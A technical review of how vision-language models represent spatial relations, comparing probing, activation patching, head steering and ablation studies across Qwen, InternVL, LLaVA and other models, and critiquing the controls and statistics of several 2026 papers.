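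How heads are chosen can matter in practice. In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) steered language models on mathematics questions. Steering the heads with the most accurate probes lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on one benchmark from 40.8% to 23.6%. Their own method, which selects heads by their estimated effect on the first word of the answer, raised accuracy on another benchmark by an average of 16 points across three models. The two methods also steer in somewhat different directions, so head selection doesn't explain the whole difference. But the new method brought no reliable benefit when applied to random heads.

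### Limits of the patching evidence

Patching does not identify a head whose output is the same in both runs, even an essential one such as a head that recognises the mug. Swapping two objects can also change more than their relation. An object that moves to the front looks larger and usually sits lower in the picture, so a head that seems to track depth might instead respond to size or vertical position.

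The choice of pairs can even determine the result in advance. Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, studied three VLMs' wrong answers to yes-or-no questions and found that the middle layers favoured the correct answer at some point in 68 to 91% of these cases. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, none of 12,600 single-head patches corrected the answer. However, the patches always came from examples with the opposite correct answer, so when the model should have said "yes", the inserted output came from a run that correctly answered "no". An influential head would push the model further towards "no", so the lack of corrections is weak evidence that heads don't matter.

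Stöhr and colleagues avoid this problem by using matched pairs that the model already answers correctly. Their scores therefore describe how correct answers arise, and the model's errors may involve other heads. Their scenes are also very simple, with two objects each, and no question requires judging which way an object faces, how far away it is or how to get past it. The heads they identify therefore cover a much narrower range of tasks than CogVSR's category of spatial perception.

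Most patching experiments are small because patching takes a lot of compute. In InternVL3.5-4B, testing 1,152 heads on 300 rendered pairs in both directions takes nearly 700,000 patched runs for one relation. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all heads with two forward passes and one backward pass. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) used it to find a head that attends to the relevant regions in questions about "on top of". This method could make it practical to study larger models, but it gives a linear approximation of each head's effect instead of a direct measurement.

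Testing heads one at a time can also miss some that matter, because heads that carry overlapping information can compensate for one another. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) reports that groups of heads that retrieve information from text can be critical even if patching them individually does little. Stöhr and colleagues partly address this problem by ablating their top-ranked heads together.

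### Do probing and patching find the same heads?

No published study appears to have ranked the heads of one VLM by both probing and patching and compared the rankings. Stöhr and colleagues argue that researchers should choose heads by their effect on the answer, but they did not test heads selected by probing. They applied the steering rule used by Ma and colleagues to heads they had found by patching. The two papers also have no models in common.

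The closest comparison is by Kadir and Sonntag, who ran the same two tests on 12 sets of heads from Qwen3-VL-8B, all selected by attention. When they blocked the heads from attending to the image, the sets selected by attention from the words of the question mattered more than those selected by attention from the last token. When they redirected the heads' attention, none of the 12 sets steered the answer better than random heads from the same layers, so this test did not separate the sets. They did not use probes or patching to select heads, but the same design would also work for heads selected by either method.

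Qwen2.5-VL-7B would be a good place to start, since Ma and colleagues have already scored its heads by probing and Liu and colleagues by patching. Researchers could compare the two rankings, then ablate the heads that appear in only one of them. If the model answers left-right questions just as well without the heads found only by probing, those heads probably detect that a question is spatial without helping to answer it.

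## What individual spatial heads compute

A high recovery score shows that a head affects the answer to a spatial question, but not what the head does. The head might match the word "mug" to a location in the picture, or it might only carry information about that location to the end of the question. Stöhr and colleagues patched each head at every token at once, so their scores cannot distinguish between these two roles.

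Other researchers have patched heads at a single token, using pairs of pictures in which each function a head might perform would produce a different answer. Together, their studies trace how information about position travels from the vision encoder to the final word. No model appears in all of the studies, so this path combines results from several models, many of them from Alibaba's Qwen family.

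### The encoder's position code

The vision encoder marks each patch with its row and column before any decoder head runs. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder rotates a patch's query and key by angles proportional to its row and column numbers, while InternVL3's encoder adds a learned vector for each position before its first layer. Apart from this position encoding, an encoder processes a patch in nearly the same way wherever it is in the image.

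*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* tested how much left-right answers depend on the code by mirroring it without changing a single pixel. In a grid $W$ patches wide, a patch in column $w$ receives the column number

$$w' = W - 1 - w$$

With ten columns numbered from 0, a mug in column 2 is marked as being in column 7. If the model uses these numbers to tell left from right, it should answer as if someone had flipped the photograph. On left-right questions from the benchmark CV-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the answer that fits the flipped photograph 93.2% of the time. Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3-2B did so at least 84.3% of the time.

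These questions have only two options, so simply disrupting the model will often flip its answer too. To measure this, the study also scrambled the column numbers at random. Scrambles that reversed the order of the two objects changed answers 18.9 to 31.0 percentage points more often than scrambles that kept it. The order of the objects in the code therefore matters, but the order-preserving scrambles still changed many answers, so disruption probably accounts for part of the 93.2%. Shifting the numbers by half the grid also flipped most answers, but this is weaker evidence of disruption because the shift swaps the two halves of the picture and so reverses the order of any two objects on opposite sides.

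In most of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's encoder layers, a patch can attend only to patches in a small window around it. The effect of mirroring came from the four layers without this restriction, mainly the last one.

### What the decoder adds

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, asked whether the decoder gets the order of objects from the encoder or works it out itself. They tested Qwen2-VL (2B and 7B), Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma3-4B and Pixtral-12B. The simplest pictures showed three coloured squares in a row, and the models had to name the colour of the square to one side of a given square.

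Probes trained on the visual tokens over the squares identified the first, second and third position almost perfectly. When Cui and colleagues applied the same probes to the background, the predictions formed vertical strips, with tokens above and below the left square also classified as "left". They then swapped the left and right tokens using a second picture, chosen so that the swap changed the order but not the colours. In Qwen2-VL-7B, swapping the whole strips reliably changed the answer, both at the decoder's input and in its layers up to layer 24, but swapping only the tokens over the squares did not.

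A background token may carry only its own column number, or it may also carry information about nearby objects. In the second case, replacing an object's own tokens would not completely hide its location. This could partly explain why Qwen2.5-VL-7B still judged relations well after *Grounding Isn't Knowing* replaced those tokens.

Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's information about order to see what the decoder can do alone. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square alone in the middle of a picture, and the background tokens with those from an empty picture. Accuracy dropped sharply but stayed above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Exchanging only the squares' tokens in layers 11 to 20 now changed the answer. The decoder had apparently rebuilt the order in its middle layers and stored it in the objects' own tokens. This fits the finding that mirroring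 the decoder's position numbers has little effect as long as the encoder's code is intact. So in an ordinary picture, decoder heads mostly read positions that the encoder has already supplied.

Cui and colleagues also tried to strengthen the encoder's signal by adding the probes' directions to all visual tokens. On everyday photographs, this raised accuracy from 60% to 82% in Qwen2-VL-2B and from 53% to 72% in Gemma3-4B. Adding random directions raised it to 65% and 57%. They chose the strength of the added directions separately for each question, which inflates the accuracy in both conditions, but the gains persisted when they chose the strength on other data.

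It is less clear why this works. As described, the method adds the same vector to every visual token, which leaves the differences between left and right tokens unchanged. A probe trained on horizontal positions also corrected 33% of the errors about above and below, compared with 35% for a vertical probe. Cui and colleagues infer that the two axes share a code for order, but an effect largely unrelated to direction could produce the same result.

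### Attaching a place to a word

The model has to connect a position with the object named in the question. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* located this step by running the same question on a picture and its mirror image, then copying activations from one run to the other at a single layer. Copying the visual tokens changed the answer only in early layers, and copying the text tokens changed it only in later ones. Copying just the words that name the objects changed it in a narrow band in between. The activations at an object's name, such as "dog", therefore contain that object's position for a few layers in the middle of the decoder.

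The paper calls this component a spatial ID. To extract it, the researchers placed each of many objects in every cell of a 4 × 4 grid and recorded the vector $\phi$ at the object's word. They subtracted each object's average over the grid and then averaged what was left over all $N$ objects:

$$\Delta(i,j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{o}\left[\phi_o(i,j) - \bar{\phi}_o\right]$$

Suppose the vector at "dog" is (5, 1) when the dog is on the left and (5, −1) when it is on the right. Subtracting the average, (5, 0), leaves (0, 1) for left and (0, −1) for right. If "horse" gives (2, 1) and (2, −1), the remainders are the same, because the first number identifies the animal and the second its place. In real models, when the researchers plot the remainders for the 16 cells, they form an approximate grid that matches the cells' layout in the picture.

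An ordinary attention head could write such an ID without any special spatial computation. Suppose a head at the word "dog" attends to the dog's patch $p$, and the patch's vector is the sum of a part for its content and a part $P\psi(p)$ for its position. The head multiplies that vector by its value matrix $W_V$ and output matrix $W_O$. After subtraction of the average, the content drops out:

$$\Delta(p) \approx W_O W_V P\left(\psi(p) - \bar{\psi}\right)$$

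A head that only finds the dog would pass on the dog's position as a by-product. The extracted IDs fit this account fairly well, since a linear function of the position codes explained about 85% or more of the variation in the IDs. But the derivation covers a single head that attends perfectly, and the paper presents it as a sketch.

The researchers also tested whether the IDs affect answers. In 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters, they replaced an object's ID with the one most likely to reverse the answer. The median model changed its preference in about 64% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length. Random vectors probably had this much effect because they were about five times as long as the word's own activation. The difference between the two percentages is therefore more informative than the 64%.

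In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the IDs that made "above" more likely also made "front" more likely, so this model seems to lack a separate code for depth.

Song and colleagues found the same progression, from visual tokens in early layers to the objects' names and finally to the last token, in LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B. To test the link between the first two stages, they replaced the visual tokens with those from a picture in which the objects had swapped places. The location information at the objects' names changed, and the replacement reversed 51 to 69% of the answers, averaged over layers.

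Replacing only the objects and the rows or columns around them had a much smaller effect, reversing 34% of answers in LLaVA, 12% in InternVL and 5% in Pixtral. At least in InternVL and Pixtral, the position signal must extend well beyond the strips that Cui and colleagues identified.

Besides spatial IDs, the model needs to track which object the question asks about. Song and colleagues found a separate direction in the activations at the objects' names that distinguishes the object being located from the one it is compared with. Disrupting that direction made the models worse at questions that depend on that distinction.

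*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) describes two routes for visual information. The information either stays in the visual tokens until it moves to the last token in a later layer, or passes through the question's tokens first. Song and colleagues associate spatial relations with the route through the question.

### Finding a place and fetching what is there

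Spatial IDs are properties of a token's whole vector. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, attributed their use to particular heads. They gave Qwen2-VL-7B an unfinished description, such as "There is an orange triangle and a", for a picture that also contained a purple triangle. The model has to name the missing object, so the correct next word is "purple".

Assouel and colleagues proposed that two sets of heads do this in turn at the last token. Position ID heads work out where the missing object is, and feature retrieval heads then fetch its colour and shape from that place. To separate the two sets, they patched from two different pictures while keeping the text the same. In the original picture, the orange triangle is on the left and the purple one on the right. One of the other pictures swaps them, and the other turns the purple triangle pink:

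| | Original picture | Triangles swapped | Purple turned pink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | purple | purple | pink |
| Output of a position ID head | right | left | right |
| Output of a feature retrieval head | purple | purple | pink |
| Original picture, position ID head patched | | orange | purple |
| Original picture, feature retrieval head patched | | purple | pink |

The swapped picture gives the more interesting result. "Purple" is correct in both runs, so copying an answer from one to the other would change nothing. But if the patched head outputs "left", and later heads fetch the colour from the left of the original picture, the model answers "orange". That answer is wrong for both pictures and hard to explain unless the patched head encodes a location.

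The heads that passed this test were mainly in layers 18 to 21, and those that passed the colour test were in layers 21 to 27. The five highest-scoring position ID heads attended mostly to the words for the object already mentioned, while the top feature retrieval heads attended to the patches of the object about to be described.

Assouel and colleagues also swapped the positional part of the keys between two objects' patches. If a feature retrieval head's query specifies a location, this swap should make the head retrieve features from the wrong object. When they made the swap in layers 21 to 28, the model named the other object's colour in 93 to 99% of cases. Swapping in all layers, or only in those before layer 21, was far less effective.

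*Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), the expanded version of the study, covers seven models from the Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-OneVision families. It adds an earlier step, in which "ID retrieval heads" find the position of the object mentioned in the text. In Qwen2-VL these heads are mostly in layers 12 to 16. The paper renames the position ID heads "ID selection heads", because their proposed function is to select the position of the next object.

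However, the patching test cannot establish that these heads make the choice. With only two triangles, the position of the mentioned one determines the position of the missing one, and both positions reverse when the triangles swap. A head that only relays that the mentioned triangle is on the left would therefore also pass the test, as long as a later component infers that the missing one is on the right. These heads' attention to the words for the mentioned object fits this explanation at least as well as it fits the heads making the choice.

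The highest head scores, measured as the change in the difference between two logits, also varied between steps. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they were about 2 for feature retrieval and about 0.2 for ID retrieval. A change of 0.2 shifts the odds between the two answers by roughly a fifth. ID retrieval may be spread across many heads, or heads closer to the output may simply affect the output more directly.

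Intervening on groups of heads had much larger effects. In computer-generated scenes with two animals, changing the position IDs used by any of the three sets of heads switched the answer in more than 79% of cases in every model. These are best-case figures, because the researchers tried many intervention strengths and numbers of heads and reported the best combination.

The same heads may also be involved in some errors. The original study tested Qwen2-VL-7B on grids of nine objects. Its accuracy was 99% when the objects all differed in colour and shape, but 89% when they combined just three colours and three shapes. Its position signals were also weaker for these similar objects. Replacing the last token's state in layer 18 with an average state for the correct position raised the 89% to 94%. On grids of 16, the same replacement raised accuracy on similar objects from 59% to 70%, compared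 with 79% for distinct objects. Since the inserted state contains the correct position, about half of the extra errors on similar objects seem to come from the model's failure to find that position.

### Gaze heads

Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, looked for heads whose attention follows whatever the model is describing. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B about each panel of a six-panel comic strip in turn and measured how much attention the last token of the prompt paid to each panel. A head's gaze score is its average attention to the right one:

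$$\text{gaze score} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}$$

$A_{k,k}$ is the attention on panel $k$ when the question is about panel $k$, averaged over 500 strips. A head that always attends to the first panel scores at most 1/6, while one that puts all its attention on the requested panel scores 1. Gandikota and Bau selected the 100 highest-scoring heads out of 1,152, most of them in layers 20 to 28. When the model described a strip freely, these heads' attention moved from panel to panel along with the text.

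To test whether this attention determines what the model describes, they forced the heads to attend to a panel of their choice. Before the softmax, they added a very large number to the scores of that panel's tokens and subtracted it from those of the other panels. Attention to the text stayed as it was. They then asked what was happening in the strip, and another language model judged which panel the answer described. With six panels, guessing would give 16.7%:

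| Number of heads redirected | Gaze heads | Localization heads | Random heads from layers 20 to 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.3% | 24.3% | 9.8% |
| 50 | 63.2% | 41.7% | 15.7% |
| 100 | 83.1% | 60.2% | 14.6% |
| 200 | 73.0% | 58.8% | 13.5% |

Of the top 100 localization heads, selected by the method of Kang, Kim and colleagues, 26 are also gaze heads. Redirecting all 1,152 heads gave 0.9%, because the model stopped producing usable text.

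The random heads are a good control because they come from a similar range of layers, but the choice of control affects the result. When Gandikota and Bau instead drew random heads from the lower half of the gaze ranking, regardless of layer, redirection succeeded 38.6% of the time. Forcing many heads in early layers onto one panel may limit what the rest of the decoder receives about the other panels. Success also varied with the wording of the question, from 64.7% to 83.1% over five versions.

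It is not clear why Kadir and Sonntag had no such success when they redirected heads in the same model.

Gandikota and Bau could also change the target mid-description. When they switched to a new panel every 50 tokens, the model usually finished its sentence and then described that panel. The model kept numbering its descriptions "1, 2, 3" even though the panels came in a different order, so the numbering seems to depend on something other than the gaze heads. In everyday photographs, directing the gaze heads to an object made the model name it 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% for random heads.

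The method worked in four sizes of Qwen3-VL and in Ovis1.5, Qwen2-VL and InternVL3.5, with success rates between 63% and 83%. It was much less effective in LLaVA-1.5-13B (39.0%), LLaVA-NeXT-7B (35.3%) and Bunny-3B (8.3%). Gandikota and Bau note that these three models were trained with frozen vision encoders and suggest this may be why.

But the 2026 study by Assouel and colleagues found feature retrieval heads in LLaVA-1.5-13B, and their function is very close to that of gaze heads. The model may therefore have such heads without responding to this test. One possible reason is that a strip of six panels leaves each panel with few of LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens.

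### From the question to the answer

Redirecting gaze heads overrides where the model would otherwise attend, so it does not show how the model selects that location. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) traces the earlier steps in Qwen3-VL-8B. Its pictures are strips of panels, with a shape and a letter in each panel, and a typical question is "What is the letter inside the star?"

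They patched from a source run into a target run with a different picture and a different question. Each kind of information that a head might carry then leads to a different letter. Here is an invented pair:

| Panel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target (asks for the star) | star, A | heart, B | circle, C | square, D |
| Source (asks for the heart) | circle, W | square, X | heart, Y | star, Z |

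Without patching, the model answers A on the target run. If the patch carries the source's finished answer, the model answers Y. If it carries only the request for a heart, the model finds the heart in the target picture and answers B. If it carries the source's layout, the model looks for the star in panel 4 and answers D. If it carries a pointer to panel 3, where the source's heart was, the model answers C.

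Patching the whole residual stream at the colon just before the answer had almost no effect up to layer 20. Patching at layers 23 to 29 made the model give the answer expected if the patch carried a pointer to a place, and from layer 30 the model mostly copied the source's letter. The model therefore selects a place before it retrieves the letter there. Gandikota and colleagues then searched for the heads responsible for each step, ranking them on one set of pairs and testing them on 500 others.

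**Binding heads** match the requested shape to a panel. There are 16, in layers 15 to 21, and they act at the word "star", well before the answer. Patching their outputs moved the pointer in 85.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% for random heads from the same layers. Their queries carried the request and their keys carried the layout. Patching only the queries of eight heads gave the answer B in the example above 81.0% of the time, while letting eight heads read the source's keys gave D 83.1% of the time.

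The 16 **relay heads**, mostly in layers 19 to 23, carry the pointer from "star" to the colon. When the researchers stopped these heads from reading the text, the model gave the right letter 7.8% of the time, compared with 99.8% when they did the same to random heads.

**Gaze heads** use the pointer to retrieve the letter. Patching the queries of 32 gaze heads in layers 19 to 34 moved the answer to the panel chosen in the source run in 74.0% of cases, while patching random heads never did. Gaze heads seem to return a concept rather than a word, because when the questions were asked in four languages, patching these heads changed which shape the model named but never the language of the answer. Another 16 heads, called **language heads**, determined the language, and the last MLPs produced the word.

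Of these 32 gaze heads, 23 are among the 100 that Gandikota and Bau published, where chance would give about three. The published heads thus correspond to the step of reading from a place that other heads have already identified. The 32 heads are also more effective on this task than the full published set, which moved the answer in 64.2% of cases when the queries of all 100 heads were patched. The other 77 published heads are not necessarily mistakes, because describing a comic requires more than reading letters, and a search with drawn objects instead of letters found partly different heads.

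The model can also identify the letter without the gaze heads. With all 32 blocked from attending to the image, it still answered correctly 88.2% of the time, because attention from the tokens between "star" and the colon had also retrieved the letter. Blocking both routes reduced accuracy to 2.6%.

When several panels contain a heart, the model has to list their letters in order, and no small set of heads was specific to tracking its progress through the list. The model could store the number of panels listed, the set of panels listed or the position of the last one. Gandikota and colleagues took the state at the comma after the model had listed panels 2 and 4 in one run, and patched it into another run with hearts in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6. A stored number would lead the model to panel 3, a set to panel 1 and a position to panel 6. With the patch in layer 20, the model went to panel 6 in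 98.4% of cases.

The binding heads help set this position by matching each newly written letter to its panel. But the choice of the next panel was spread over layers 20 to 25, and no small group of heads controlled it. Binding, relay and gaze heads appeared in Qwen3-VL models from 2 to 32 billion parameters, but only the 8B and 32B versions tracked their position this cleanly.

### One label, several computations

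The steps in the two series of studies match in part, although the researchers used different names, tasks and models:

| Step | Qwen2-VL-7B (28 layers) | Qwen3-VL-8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Match a named object to a place | ID retrieval heads, layers 12–16 | Binding heads, layers 15–21 |
| Carry the place to the last token | Not tested separately | Relay heads, layers 19–23 |
| Choose the next object | ID selection heads, layers 18–19 | Spread over layers 20–25 |
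| Fetch what is at the place | Feature retrieval heads, layers 20–27 | Gaze heads, layers 19–34 |

The disagreement about choosing the next object would disappear if the ID selection heads turned out to be relay heads. Running both sets of tests on one model would show whether they are.

None of these heads has been shown to judge whether one object is left of another. They use locations to find a colour or a letter. To answer whether a dog is left of a horse, the model also has to compare two locations and track which animal the question asks about. Song and colleagues measured the information this comparison needs, but did not trace it to particular heads. The heads that Stöhr and colleagues found by swapping objects may include some that make the comparison, but a head that only relays information would also score well in their test.

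A category such as CogVSR's "spatial perception" could therefore combine heads that do quite different things, or separate heads that do the same thing. A binding head helps answer "Where is the dog relative to the horse?", which CogVSR labels as spatial, and "What colour is the dog?", which it labels as low-level perception. Such a head may score low for both categories.

Ablation has a similar problem, because removing the relay heads would ruin the answers even though the model could still find both animals in the picture.

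## What happens when the heads are removed

Researchers have been removing attention heads since 2019, when Michel and colleagues tested the 144 heads of BERT, an early language model from Google. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), most of those heads contributed very little. Two later studies used the probes described earlier to choose heads in VLMs, then removed them in groups. *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* used the CogVision questions, and Ma and colleagues used CogVSR.

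Both studies multiply the output of every selected head by 0.001, so the +0.42 in the dog example would become +0.00042. They then run the model on the test subquestions again. As a control, they do the same with an equal number of randomly chosen heads.

They use a language model to judge whether each answer is correct (Qwen3-30B for CogVision, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for CogVSR). They also score answers with an automatic rule that compares texts. An answer passes if its BLEU score exceeds 0.8, or if its ROUGE score or its similarity in meaning exceeds 0.6. BLEU and ROUGE measure how many words and word sequences two texts share.

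### How far accuracy falls

In CogVSR, removing the spatial perception heads cost the models between 14 and 30 percentage points on spatial perception steps, as measured by the text rule:

| Model | Random heads removed | Spatial perception heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 56.82% | 34.37% |
| InternVL3-8B | 68.12% | 42.07% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.88% | 42.94% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.92% | 53.42% |
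| Llama-3.2-11B | 70.44% | 40.58% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 82.07% | 68.26% |

The judge's scores fell by similar amounts, from 80.04% to 57.69% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 61.37% to 37.92% in InternVL3-2B, and from 74.95% to 44.73% in Llama-3.2-11B.

These drops are large, but the models kept between 58% and 83% of their original accuracy, so the heads are important for spatial steps but not strictly necessary. Removing heads for other functions reduced performance just as much. Removing the knowledge recall heads lowered InternVL3-2B's text score on recall steps from 64.11% to 31.49%, and removing the decision-making heads lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's judged score on decision steps from 86.51% to 59.41%.

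CogVision removes the top 10% of heads for each function. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, that is 58 of 576 heads, and several functions collapsed almost completely. The other models varied much more. These scores are averages over five runs:

| Model | Type of step | Measure | Random heads removed | Functional heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Low-level visual reception | judge | 70.97% | 12.9% |
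| | Math reasoning | judge | 65.85% | 0% |
| | Inference | judge | 85.32% | 1.27% |
| | Decision-making | judge | 63.44% | 1.56% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Low-level visual reception | judge | 83.2% | 30.0% |
| | High-level visual reception | judge | 84.57% | 73.21% |
| | Math reasoning | text | 72.94% | 72.55% |
| InternVL3-8B | Low-level visual reception | judge | 92.2% | 68.78% |
| InternVL3-2B | Math reasoning | text | 90.97% | 64.52% |
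| Gemma 3n E2B | Visual knowledge recall | text | 62.57% | 8.57% |
| | High-level visual reception | text | 67.64% | 63.48% |

Removing the math heads destroyed math reasoning in Qwen2.5-VL-3B but made almost no difference in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a larger model of the same family. Either the larger model depends less on any 10% of its heads, or the probe picked the wrong heads in it.

The study also removed increasing numbers of heads from Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Removing up to 10% at random had little effect, but removing a similar number of functional heads caused a steep decline in performance, so the number of heads removed can't by itself explain that decline. Random removal also did severe damage once more than 25% of the heads were gone.

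The CogVision paper says the later decline occurs when random removal begins to hit critical heads. But a random tenth of the heads already contains about 6 of the 58 assigned to any one function, and a random quarter contains about 14. Apparently, either the model tolerates losing a few of them, or the damage from all the missing heads adds up until later layers can no longer work normally.

The number of random heads that must be removed to do harm also differs between models. Stöhr and colleagues replaced random heads with their averages and counted how many they had to replace to remove at least 90% of the logit difference between two opposite directions. The median was 91 heads in Gemma3-4B (33% of the decoder's heads), 208 in Ministral3-3B (25%) and 576 in InternVL3.5-4B (50%).

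There is no comparable curve for CogVSR's spatial heads. The gradual-removal figure in that paper covers visual reception, decision-making and inference, which is not one of CogVSR's eight functions.

### Are the random heads a fair control?

The control scores in CogVSR have an odd feature. InternVL3-2B's scores with random heads removed, as noted earlier, are identical to its scores with no heads removed. The same is true of three other models in the version of 21 March 2026:

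| Model | Type of step | Measure | Random heads removed | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | Spatial perception | judge | 61.37% | 61.37% |
| | Spatial perception | text | 56.82% | 56.82% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Spatial perception | judge | 80.04% | 80.04% |
| | Decision-making | judge | 86.51% | 86.51% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | Spatial perception | judge | 74.95% | 74.95% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | Spatial perception | text | 82.07% | 82.07% |

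Random removal probably changed at least some of these scores, since Ma and colleagues report "minor degradation" from it and removing heads usually changes the score at least a little. For example, when they removed the heads selected at the last token of the answer, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's judged score on spatial steps rose from 80.04% to 84.33%.

A simpler explanation is that one set of scores was mistakenly used for both the unmodified model and the random-removal control. If the scores belong to the unmodified model, the 22-point drop in Qwen2.5-VL-7B is still a real effect of removing the spatial heads, but the study would have no evidence that removing the same number of other heads is harmless. If the scores come from random removal, the control is sound, but the baselines in the other experiments are wrong.

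CogVision reports 63.44% accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on decision-making steps with random heads removed, but 29.73% for the unmodified model in its steering experiment. Removing heads is unlikely to double a model's accuracy, so the ablation was probably restricted to steps the model had originally answered correctly, a filter the paper describes for a related experiment.

In that case, the unmodified model should score close to 100%, which would mean that removing random heads lowered its scores by over 30 points on both decision-making and math. This would be hard to reconcile with the curve showing that removing 10% of heads at random has little effect. Removing the functional heads does much more damage either way, but removing random heads could do more harm than the paper suggests.

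Neither study mentions drawing the random heads from the same layers as the functional ones. The layer average in the probe's input can concentrate the selected heads in a few layers, and removing concentrated heads may do more damage than removing scattered ones. In CogVision, inference heads are also more common in the higher layers.

Kadir and Sonntag show how much the conclusion of an ablation test can depend on the choice of control. They drew random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the set they were testing. In a stricter version, each replacement head also attended to images about as much as the head it replaced. The damage from removing the random sets varied widely. Removing one of the tested sets did more damage than removing any of the 20 stricter random sets, but at least one of the 20 sets matched only by layer did as much damage or more.

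The number of random sets also limits the strength of the conclusion. If a tested set does more damage than all 20 random ones, the probability of that by chance is 1 in 21, or about 0.048. Kadir and Sonntag repeated two of their comparisons with 250 random sets, which lowers the smallest possible probability to about 0.004.

CogVision's averages come from only five runs, so the study used a t-test to compare the difference between functional and random heads with the variation between runs. CogVision describes this difference as significant in nearly all cases, but in its published results, 11 of the 48 comparisons have a p-value above 0.05 and one is printed as exactly 0.05. The other 36 are below 0.05, when chance alone would produce two or three, so the functional heads clearly matter more than random ones overall. The difference is not significant for some functions in some models, including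 visual knowledge recall in Qwen2.5-VL-3B (p = 0.43) and language information extraction in InternVL3-2B (p = 0.88).

Setting a head's output to zero at the wrong point in the code can spoil an ablation experiment. In many programs, the obvious point is the wrong one, because it comes after the layer has mixed the outputs of all its heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) tested this mistake on a copying task in a model with 144 heads. The measured effects had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two methods shared none of their top five heads. CogVision and CogVSR avoid the problem if their code follows their published formula, which applies the factor of 0.001 before the mixing.

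The same paper ranked heads on one set of examples, measured the damage from removing them on another, and compared its top five heads with 1,000 matched random sets. CogVision and CogVSR appear to rank heads and test their removal on the same questions, since both report importance scores for the test set and then measure ablations on it. This could exaggerate the effect somewhat, though the scores reflect how well a head identifies the type of step, not how much damage its removal does.

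### Scores below the level of guessing

Ma and colleagues also removed the spatial perception heads while the models answered whole questions from the four benchmarks behind CogVSR. This experiment has no random control:

| Benchmark | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Llama-3.2-11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSR | 64.35% → 24.13% | 62.47% → 21.76% | 65.82% → 17.94% |
| Spatial457 | 41.23% → 14.97% | 38.71% → 12.43% | 32.18% → 9.86% |
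| SpatialEval | 47.92% → 20.08% | 45.33% → 18.57% | 39.61% → 15.19% |
| 3DSRBench | 36.58% → 12.39% | 34.16% → 10.84% | 28.87% → 8.72% |

The VSR scores are too low to be explained by a loss of spatial ability alone. VSR tests whether a model can tell if a statement such as "The dog is facing the horse" is true or false. As with POPE's yes-or-no questions, a model that has lost only the relevant ability should still be right about half the time, provided both answers are about equally common. Ma and colleagues used 200 questions per benchmark, so chance would typically shift the score by three or four points, which is far too little to explain a score of 18%.

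A score below 50% probably means that many of the responses contained no usable answer. A model could also score that low by identifying the relation and then reporting the opposite, but this would require the ability that the ablation is supposed to have removed.

The scores allow a rough estimate of how many responses were unusable. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B guesses whenever it gives a usable answer, its score of 21.76% means that about 44% of its responses were usable. If its usable answers were as accurate as before the ablation, only 35% were. Under these two assumptions, between 52% and 73% of responses were unusable across the three models. The second assumption would mean that the models kept all of their spatial ability and lost only the ability to respond properly.

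The SpatialEval results point the same way. The examples in the paper have four options, so guessing should give about 25%, but all three models scored between 15% and 20% after the ablation. The exact values should be treated with some caution. Marking 200 answers right or wrong can only produce multiples of 0.5%, and most of the published scores are not multiples of 0.5%, so either the number of questions or the scoring must have differed from the paper's description.

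CogVision gives an example of an unusable response. Before the ablation, a model correctly stated that drivers must stop at the stop sign. With its heads for language information extraction removed, it replied "Your answer here". The answer template in the CogVSR prompt uses these words as a placeholder, and the CogVision prompt is nearly identical, so the model probably copied them. The judge would count this as a failure to understand the text, though the model may have understood it and failed to fill in the template.

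Other published failures look more like the loss of a particular skill, because the answers are fluent and relevant but contain a specific mistake. Without its math heads, a model listed three purple cylinders but counted them as two. It then added six correctly, giving a total of eight instead of nine. Without its heads for high-level visual reception, a model given a picture of soup and a sandwich answered that the only food was a sandwich. The paper doesn't report how common each kind of failure is.

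The text rule can't fill this gap because it measures spatial mistakes poorly. Suppose the correct answer is "The dog is on the right and the horse is on the left", and the model swaps "left" and "right". The longest sequence of words the two sentences share in order still covers 11 of 13 words, or 85%, so the wrong answer passes the ROUGE threshold of 0.6. If the ablation had mainly caused fluent answers with the wrong direction, the text score should have fallen less than the judge's score. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both fell by about 22 points. This is consistent with the ablation also damaging the form of the answers, but the evidence is weak because many answers are shorter than this example.

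In *Process then Retrieve* (2026), removing the vision heads that contributed most to a VLM's output gradually worsened its image captions. A judge accepted 83% of the captions before any heads were removed, 81% after five were removed, 78% after ten and 66% after 20. With 50 heads removed, the model still wrote captions, but they relied heavily on generic expectations from language instead of the picture.

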